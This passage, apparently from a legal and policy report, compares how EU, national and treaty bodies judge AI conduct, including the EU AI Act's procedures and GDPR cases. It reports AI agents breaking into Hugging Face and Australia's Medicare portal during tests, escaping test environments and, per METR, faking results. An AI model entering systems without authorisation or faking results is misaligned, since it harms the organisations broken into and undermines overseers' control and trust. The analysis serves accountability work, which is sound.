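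If an authority objects, or the Commission thinks the ban is contrary to EU law, the Commission consults both sides and decides whether the ban is justified. The European Commission's *Article 81* gives the Commission six months to decide, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. The time runs from France's notification, so an objection on the last permitted day leaves only three months, or 30 days. If the Commission upholds the ban, all member states must take appropriate measures against the system; otherwise, France must lift the ban. The Commission comes closest to a judicial role here, because it settles a dispute between states about how the law applies to known conduct, although unlike a court it can also start the dispute itself.

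If nobody objects in time, France's measure counts as justified and the other states must act on it. One strict authority can therefore decide the outcome for all 27 countries. But any of the 26 other authorities can object, and if each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one objection would be 74%.

EU product law has used this kind of procedure for years. In 2015, for example, the Commission upheld a Latvian ban on an Italian company's lawnmower, and the General Court dismissed the company's challenge in 2017. A lawnmower stays the same during the procedure, but an AI company could change its model several times in six months, and the Commission would have to decide whether it was still judging the same system.

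The procedure also applies only when a member state has taken a measure. If Ireland does nothing about a system that France would ban, there is no Irish measure to object to. Either France has to act first, or the Commission has to use its general power to sue member states that fail to apply EU law. Article 82, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, adds a similar review for systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. In that review, the Commission can also propose a different measure.

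Companies will make most of the first judgements about high-risk systems themselves. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), developers in seven of the eight main areas of use assess their own systems without an outside certifier. In the eighth, biometrics, a developer that needs a certifier can generally choose any approved one, and might look for the most lenient. If a certifier is incompetent and the state that approved it fails to act, the Commission can suspend the approval.

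Technical standards should reduce the differences. A system that meets an official European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. If the standards organisations are late, the Commission can write its own specifications, but representatives of the member states vote on the draft. This gives a political body some control over the rule, but not over how an official applies it to a particular company.

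| Question | Who decides | Discretion | Role the Commission plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did training exceed 10²⁵ FLOP? | The developer first, then the Commission | Small | Expert |
| Has the developer rebutted the presumption? | Commission | Considerable | Expert, with a duty to answer legal arguments |
| Does a smaller model carry systemic risk? | Commission, perhaps after an alert | Large | Expert, but political in choosing which models to examine |
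| What can the model do? | AI Office and outside experts | Choice of tests | Expert |
| Which order or fine should follow? | Commission | Large, up to the maximum fine | Partly judicial, partly political |
| Was a national ban justified? | Commission | Depends on the prohibition | Mostly judicial |
| Was the Commission's decision lawful? | EU courts | Limited by law and precedent | Defendant |

### August to December 2026

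OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their agents' break-ins before making them public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. The most prominent break-in was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. At the end of July, the Commission's powers had not yet taken effect, and its officials left open whether they would follow up formally.

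The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and how the companies monitor use of their models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

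In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The technology site KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November (*L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*).

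In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had announced no finding or fine against a model developer. No Article 81 decision about an AI system was publicly known either.

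In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Press accounts of the Commission's investigation name only OpenAI and Anthropic. This may be because Google disclosed its incident later, or Google may have received a request that nobody has reported, since the Commission does not name the recipients. But if the Commission never asks Google the same questions, it will need to explain why.

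#### Does the Act cover tests?

Lawyers have challenged the Commission's authority over the break-ins because they happened during tests. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer places it on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, also say it does not cover this phase, according to The New Indian Express. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, says the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

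Article 55 supports Regnier, because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that stem from a model's *development* as well as its sale and use. The exemption, which is worded more generally, supports the lawmakers. The exemption has an exception for tests in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape hardly fits the Act's definition of these as tests that a company carries out to collect data about a system's intended use.

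Much may depend on whether the model was already on sale. If the developer in A had run its test with a model that European customers were using, the exemption for models not yet on the market would be a weak defence. If the model was unreleased, the defence would be much stronger, even though the shipping company would have lost the same 4,000 records. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment, which would let it judge the developer's precautions without deciding whether each act by an agent was unlawful. If the Commission imposes a fine, the General Court will probably make the final decision.

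#### Which incidents count as serious?

Developers of systemic-risk models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay, so the developer decides first whether an incident crosses the threshold. In one case, between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki as a noticeboard. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about the wiki, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). But it filed no formal report about another incident, "RubyGems", although it was in contact with the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

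Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face but that future incidents may not be reportable. Herbosch is a member of the Commission's scientific panel, so this is unlikely to be a hostile reading of the law. A voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed is more precise. For example, it sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, but the company still has to judge whether the breach is serious.

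The victim of an attack has little control over what happens next. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that private complaints to the AI Office cannot concern the duties of general-purpose model developers. But a company that builds a product on a model can complain about its developer, and the developer's staff can report it anonymously. If state B were in the EU, the shipping company could write to the AI Office but would have no formal right to complain about the developer's duties.

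#### Staff and politics

The AI Office is small for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 people worked on AI safety before the powers took effect, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that 38 more would join the office. The New Indian Express gives a total staff of about 125, slightly below Agence Europe's 140. Benifei wants the office to have more technical staff and operational independence.

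Independence matters because the main defendants are American. After the EU announced a fine of €890 million for Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump threatened that it would pay "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group that wants early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Act has no deadline for opening proceedings against a model developer, so the Commission can wait for a better political moment, much as the nuclear agency's Board did with Iran. If it waits until January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it is being cautious towards Washington or its 125 people are still reading the replies.

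### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

European data protection law has a longer record of decisions about AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and an independent authority in each member state enforces it. The authority in the state where a company has its main EU office leads cases involving that company, but if the company has no EU office, every authority can act separately.

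OpenAI had no EU office when ChatGPT became popular. In March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for using personal data to train the model. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks, until OpenAI gave users more information and ways to object. No other EU authority imposed a similar block. The French, Spanish and Polish authorities opened investigations that year, and the head of the Irish authority warned against rushing into bans that would not stand up.

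The Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, in the best-known European decision against an AI company. In March 2026, three years after the authority had blocked ChatGPT, a court in Rome overturned the fine, although a further appeal was possible. Because OpenAI had opened an office in Dublin, the Irish authority became responsible for its conduct from February 2024 onward.

Authorities also responded in different ways to the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot, though all were applying the same regulation. In January 2025 the Italian authority blocked the chatbot within days of asking DeepSeek for information, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. Authorities in France and Ireland asked questions, and the Dutch authority warned users about the service. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the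 app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent users' data to China without adequate protection.

These differences are weaker evidence of inconsistent law than they appear, because most authorities never contradicted Italy by deciding that ChatGPT or DeepSeek was lawful. They may have had fewer staff or preferred to wait for a common position. The effect on users was still unequal, since Italians lost access to services that French people with the same rights could keep using.

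Authorities can also reach the same position without a binding decision. When Meta planned to train AI on Europeans' public posts, the Irish authority asked for changes and then raised no further objection in May 2025. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused after a preliminary review. Hamburg's data protection commissioner dropped his own urgent procedure in favour of a common European approach. The authorities agreed partly because a powerful lead authority acted first, so their agreement doesn't show that all the others would have reached the same conclusion independently.

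### Binding decisions by other regulators

When the lead authority and the other authorities involved disagree, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board under the GDPR. The Board's members are mainly the heads of the national authorities, who are independent of their governments, so it resembles an expert body more than a council of states. It has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months if the case is complex. If it misses that deadline, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority.

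Between 2020 and 2023 the Board settled nine disputes in this way and issued two other decisions under an urgent procedure. None was about a general-purpose AI model, but they show how much a second decision-maker can change the result. The table lists four cases in which Ireland led.

| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine | Time from start of case to final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 | 1 year 11 months |
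| WhatsApp, information for users | €30–50 million | €225 million | 2 years 8 months |
| Facebook, personalised advertising | €28–36 million | €210 million | 4 years 7 months |
| Facebook, data transfers to the United States | None | €1.2 billion | 2 years 9 months |

In the WhatsApp and Facebook advertising cases, the final fine was between four and a half and seven and a half times the Irish proposal. Part of the increase came from new findings of violation and part from a stricter approach to the same facts. Without the Board, a company could have gained a great deal by locating its office in Dublin. But the Board takes up a dispute only after the lead authority has finished a draft and another authority has objected to it. Most of the delay came before that point. EU legislators have since adopted deadlines for cross-border investigations, generally 12 to 15 months, which will apply from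 April 2027.

Judicial review added more years. WhatsApp challenged the Board's decision in 2021, and the General Court ruled in 2022 that the company could not sue the Board directly. The Court of Justice reversed that ruling in February 2026 and sent the case back, so it took more than four years to settle whether the case could be heard. In a separate, faster case, the General Court held in January 2025 that the Board may order the Irish authority to investigate further, which makes it harder for a lead authority to protect a company by defining the case narrowly.

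The AI Act avoids the lead-authority problem for general-purpose models by putting the Commission in charge of all of them. Developers can't choose a lenient country, and two national offices can't reach opposite results on the same model. The drawback is that no board of independent regulators could overrule the Commission if its decisions were biased.

### A shared court and a shared market

Much of this system would be difficult to copy outside the EU. National courts can ask the Court of Justice what an EU law means, and the highest courts generally must. The answer binds courts in all 27 states, so it can settle a disagreement between judges in Rome and Cologne. If a global AI treaty had no such court, each country's judges could keep their own interpretation of "serious incident".

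The EU's Court of Justice can also fine governments to make them comply. In 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day in a dispute over judicial independence. When Poland didn't pay, the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. No global body gives a country with a large AI industry enough money to collect such fines this way.

Companies obey the EU's rules largely because they want to sell to its population of about 450 million. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, €10 billion of it from the EU, would lose much less by paying the maximum fine of €1.5 billion than by leaving. A developer with the same turnover but only €1 billion in EU sales might leave, and the Commission could then do little about a break-in that the developer's agent committed from abroad. A treaty could create similar pressure if its members agreed to close their markets together, but each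 would have to keep its market closed even when its own businesses wanted the product.

EU governments kept some decisions for themselves, even though they share a court and a market. The AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an intelligence service in A had sent the agent into the shipping company's server, the Commission would have no case under the Act, whether or not A was in the EU.

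## National and company decisions without an international body

Outside the EU, each government judges AI conduct under its own law, and in 2026 the company that had built the system often judged the conduct first. Two authorities may treat similar conduct differently because their laws differ, because they know different facts, or because one is more willing to act. A common treaty text would align the laws, and shared inspectors would help give authorities the same facts, but neither would do much about a government that is unwilling to act.

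### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this public on 21 July, about a week after the attack ended. It published the results of its own investigation on 26 August, and outside researchers published theirs the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Two of those researchers came from METR and the third from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and how they reasoned. The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, and OpenAI could redact their text. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. Because they were trying to understand the agents'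 behaviour, they established facts and did not address the legal questions.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues covered 26 June to 13 July. An independent German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers told Reuters, the newspaper's source, that the probing went beyond what OpenAI's August report described. They found no evidence that it led to a breach. The six weeks between the May event and the start of the investigators' period could matter a great deal to a legal decision, because a company is easier to blame for what happened in July if it missed a warning in May.

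The Decoder reports that METR has since asked for more than a short visit and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The researchers would be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

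No American authority is publicly known to have ruled on the attack. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). A senator can gather evidence and embarrass a company but cannot convict it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed a wider inquiry into AI companies at the end of September.

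The central claim of one private lawsuit is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. If the case survives, an American judge may have to decide whether an agent's break-in counts as the company's own conduct before any government does.

### The Australian Medicare portal

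The public record of the delays is better in Australia's case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages that a minister gave to parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, on 10 September, using an address meant for tips from the public.

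Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of it after nine days, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, 14 days after the email and 97 days after the break-in. OpenAI knew about the incident for only the last 29 of the 83 days before it sent the email, which suggests that detection was a bigger problem than reluctance to report, although four weeks is still a long time to take to report a break-in.

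Break-ins are hard to detect among so many runs. OpenAI had to search what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Suppose a billion runs contain 20 break-ins, and a search program finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the other runs. It would return 18 break-ins among about 10,000 false alarms. Three people who each read 200 records a day would need more than two weeks to check them all. Better software could shorten the list, but an outside inspector would still depend on the developer's records. A government that saw only its own server logs might never learn whose agent had accessed its servers.

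Ministers judged the break-in quickly and informally. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the entry "unauthorised" but its impact "relatively minor". He also called the agent's contact with three other websites "entirely normal" because it had obtained only public information from them. The messages released two months later show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles may not have known this, or he may have thought that a failed attempt didn't count, and Australia had no written threshold for deciding whether it did.

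The government also ordered a rapid review by the prime minister's department (PM&C). Under its *Terms of Reference*, the department examined whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient, along with reporting duties and the government's own response. The terms did not cover whether OpenAI had committed an offence. Part of the government was reviewing itself, because the department worked with several agencies, including Services Australia, which had overlooked the email.

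On 10 November, 47 days after the review began, the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it withheld the full report, apparently on national security grounds. Other countries can therefore copy the remedies only without checking the findings behind them.

The published wording is softer than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting". He plans a law next year, with a regulator to enforce it. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament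 they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that notifying was currently at their discretion.

### Four sets of incidents compared

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The tests had been running with faulty settings since as early as April. Google's disclosure in September concerned three companies. In both cases the developer supplied most of what the public knows, including the number of victims.

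| | Who established the facts | Delay before the public knew | Who has examined it, and under what test | Did anyone call it unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI, METR and Redwood staff, independent researchers | About a week | European Commission, under the AI Act; a US senator, under no fixed test; an American court, in a private suit | The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is responsible |
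| Medicare portal | OpenAI, then Australian agencies | 97 days | Australian ministers, under no stated legal test | Ministers said "unauthorised" but did not identify an offence |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Up to almost four months | European Commission, under the AI Act | No public decision known |
| Google's test | Google | — | No authority publicly known | No public decision known |

The differences in this table mostly reflect who examined each case, so they do not yet show that officials judged similar cases differently. Google's model may have done less than OpenAI's agents, or its precautions may have been better, but nobody outside the companies can currently compare the two cases.

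### Unauthorised access without intent

If a person had done what the agent did to the Medicare portal, a prosecutor would have a fairly ordinary case. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States and Australia have both joined, requires its parties to criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right". Each party prosecutes under its own law, and no international body reviews the result.

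In Australia, the basic offence requires that a person intended to access restricted data and knew the access was unauthorised. In the Information Age article *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie said that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove the intent or knowledge of the person or company that deployed the agent. Hattie expects this to be very difficult if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

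The logs might include the agent's reasoning, perhaps with a line acknowledging that the portal had refused its request. Such a line would be excellent evidence against a human intruder, but the engineer who asked for research on medical spending may not have read it until August. Under Australian law, a company can also be at fault if its corporate culture tolerated an offence. To prove that, a prosecutor would need evidence about OpenAI's management, such as earlier warnings that it ignored, and most of that evidence is in California.

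Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted Australia to prosecute anyway. Albanese said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences". In November, he did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, a repost on the news site HeadTopics, says OpenAI is not expected to face consequences.

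The law explains a good part of this outcome, even if political caution toward a powerful American company explains some of it. A government that wanted a conviction would face the same legal obstacle. The EU's position supports this reading, because under the AI Act the Commission can examine whether a developer managed its risks and does not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. With the same files, the Commission might be able to fine a company that an Australian prosecutor could not convict.

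One recommendation under consideration in Australia is a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose AI model engages in harmful conduct, if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor would not need to show that anyone at the company knew of the conduct. The test resembles the due diligence that states owe each other, and it leaves similar room for discretion. For example, if a developer had an alarm that flagged unusual network traffic and nobody looked at it over a weekend, juries might disagree about whether reasonable steps include weekend staff.

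According to the HeadTopics article, the planned rules should also give companies some protection from penalties if they report incidents in time. This could lead developers to disclose incidents they would otherwise keep private, but it would also mean treating two identical break-ins differently because one company reported sooner. That tradeoff seems worthwhile, provided the regulator still records that both companies crossed the threshold.

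### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. The decision concerned what the two models could do, but whoever made it has never published the reasons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented.

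American export law treats giving technology to a foreign national inside the country much like sending it abroad. Fortune (2026) reports that the directive covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) says the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

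The threshold is hard to identify. The government has not published the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relies on Anthropic's description, which says the order cites "national security authorities". The press release on EIN Presswire mentions concerns about the models' security capabilities. But the directive restricted access based on who the user was, not what they used the models for, so in principle an American criminal could have kept using a model that a Canadian employee of Anthropic could not.

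Without stated reasons, outsiders cannot tell what evidence the department had, how sure it was, or what had changed by 30 June. Officials may have tested the models and found them safer than they feared, Anthropic may have agreed to new controls, or pressure from customers may have been enough. Each explanation would set a different precedent. The letter also addressed only Anthropic, so it would not have bound a competitor with an equally capable model. Officials may have had a good reason to single out Anthropic, but a competitor could not have learned from the letter where the limit was.

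American export control law exempts most export control decisions from the statute that normally lets judges review the actions of federal agencies. A company can still argue that the agency violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but it cannot easily ask a judge to check whether the evidence was good enough. The EU's rules at least require the Commission to state its reasons and defend them before the General Court.

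The directive may still have been justified as an emergency measure. Suppose that 18 days without the models cost Anthropic and its customers $400 million, and that the directive would have prevented $10 billion of harm if the officials' fears were correct. By the formula for provisional orders, a probability of about 4% that the fears were correct would have been enough to justify it. But as far as the public record shows, the directive lacked a fixed expiry date and a second decision-maker who had to confirm it.

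Anthropic did not object to the power in principle. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would suit Anthropic, whose products are at stake, but other governments would also need roughly the same thing before they could rely on an American determination. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. This is a practical response to the order, but it is unrelated to how dangerous a model is.

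### OpenAI's judgement of GPT-6 Astra

Three months later, OpenAI made a comparable decision about its own product. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal safety policy. On 1 September it designated Astra as its first model at that level, and on 3 September it began releasing the model to customers. It limited access to the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers.

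Under OpenAI's framework, a "Critical" rating triggers safeguards, not a prohibition. The 2025 version defines the level, roughly, as the ability to find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. An internal advisory group of employees assesses the evidence and recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The company itself wrote the threshold, tested the model, found that it had crossed it, and decided that its own safeguards were good enough to sell a restricted version.

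The "Critical" designation deserves some credit, because it led to restrictions that made OpenAI lose customers. A company that wanted only to protect its sales could have chosen easier tests or called the result uncertain for longer. But the designation is also advertising for the model's capabilities, and OpenAI had strong reasons to look careful six weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public. The decision that the safeguards were sufficient is more worrying, because an error there would have benefited OpenAI and harmed other people.

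Self-assessment also makes it difficult to compare companies. Each developer can define its own top level, so two models with the same abilities might carry different labels. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Under a treaty with the same rule, the first violation would lower the threshold for everybody else.

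### Grok

The facts are much clearer in the scandal over Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, than in the break-ins or the June directive. In the last days of 2025 and in January 2026, users of the social network X had Grok edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Many of the images were public on X, so officials in Jakarta and London could see much the same evidence without asking the company for logs.

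| Authority | Response | Legal route |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January; restored access on conditions on 1 February | Ministry order |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January; restored access on 23 January | Regulator's order |
| United Kingdom | The regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January | Online Safety Act |
| California | The attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January | State law |
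| EU | The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January | Digital Services Act |

Most other governments took no public action against the tool.

Some of the variation comes from law. Indonesian and Malaysian officials can have a service blocked almost at once. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but it normally needs a court order to have a service blocked. It investigated X rather than Grok as a whole because the Online Safety Act covers platforms where users share content but not every chatbot. Its investigation could therefore cover an image made on X but not the same image made in Grok's separate app.

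A block does not always reflect a harsher judgement than an investigation. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia resembled provisional orders, and both countries lifted them within about three weeks. An investigation takes longer, but it can end with a large fine and a reasoned decision that other regulators can study.

The cases are less alike than they seem because the authorities acted at different times. X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and announced further restrictions on editing pictures of real people on 14 January. When the Commission acted on 26 January, the product had already changed, though the Commission could still examine whether X had assessed the risk before launching it. Malaysia lifted its block after X introduced new safeguards. A government that had not acted by February could argue that the problem had been solved, much as A's friends might argue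 that an agent is no longer a problem once A's developer has shut it down.

A lack of political will explains some of the remaining inaction. Many countries had laws against sexual images of children and could see the evidence, yet took no public action. A small country may have reasoned that X would ignore it, or that larger regulators would obtain the safeguards for everyone. If so, it based its decision on its limited power and the effort involved, and left no record of whether it thought the conduct was lawful. The EU's new ban on systems that generate such images, in force since 2 December, makes the law clearer for future cases, but it does not bind the governments that stayed silent.

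### Treaties that leave the decision to each state

Some treaties deliberately leave the decision to each state. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Members of the UN weapons talks confirmed that this duty covers AI weapons when they adopted guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

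The article does not require states to publish or share their reviews, and only a minority of states are known to carry them out systematically. Suppose states A and B each buy the same drone, which mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one in 3% of tests. A's lawyers approve it only for open desert, while B's also approve it for cities, reasoning that human pilots make similar mistakes. Both states have complied with the duty to review. The law prohibits indiscriminate weapons but sets no permitted error rate, and since neither review is public, nobody will notice that the two states disagree.

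States have some reason to keep weapons reviews secret, because a published review could tell an enemy when a drone fails. A treaty could require less than full publication, for example that each state report which tests it ran and whether it limited the weapon's use. States would also have to decide when an update makes a weapon "new", because a software company can change overnight how a drone recognises lorries, and last year's review would then describe a different weapon.

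The talks on autonomous weapons have not replaced this arrangement. They were extended in November for another two years, and until they produce a binding text, each state will keep deciding how much human control its weapons need. Campaigners and many governments ask for "meaningful human control", while American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". A reviewer could approve a drone under one phrase and reject it under the other, because neither phrase sets how long a person must have to stop an attack.

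The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, has a similar clause for civilian uses. Under Article 16, each party must assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures for certain uses of AI that "it considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party therefore decides whether a use is incompatible and whether to act. Parties report to a conference of the parties on how they carry out the convention, but the conference cannot impose a ban on a party that sees no need for one.

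Those two words have much the same effect as "considers" in the security exception of world trade law. A trade panel can at least check whether an emergency existed. The convention has no such panel, and it directs parties that disagree to negotiate or settle the dispute by other peaceful means. If B complained about AI agents that enter foreign computers, A would only have to show that it had assessed the need for a ban.

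The convention generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, except for testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because of this exception, it comes closer than many texts to covering an AI system's escape from a test. The convention also exempts activities that protect national security, and it lets each party choose whether to apply its duties directly to private companies or use other means. One party could therefore treat its developer's test as covered while another treats a similar test by its own developer as exempt, and both would be applying the convention.
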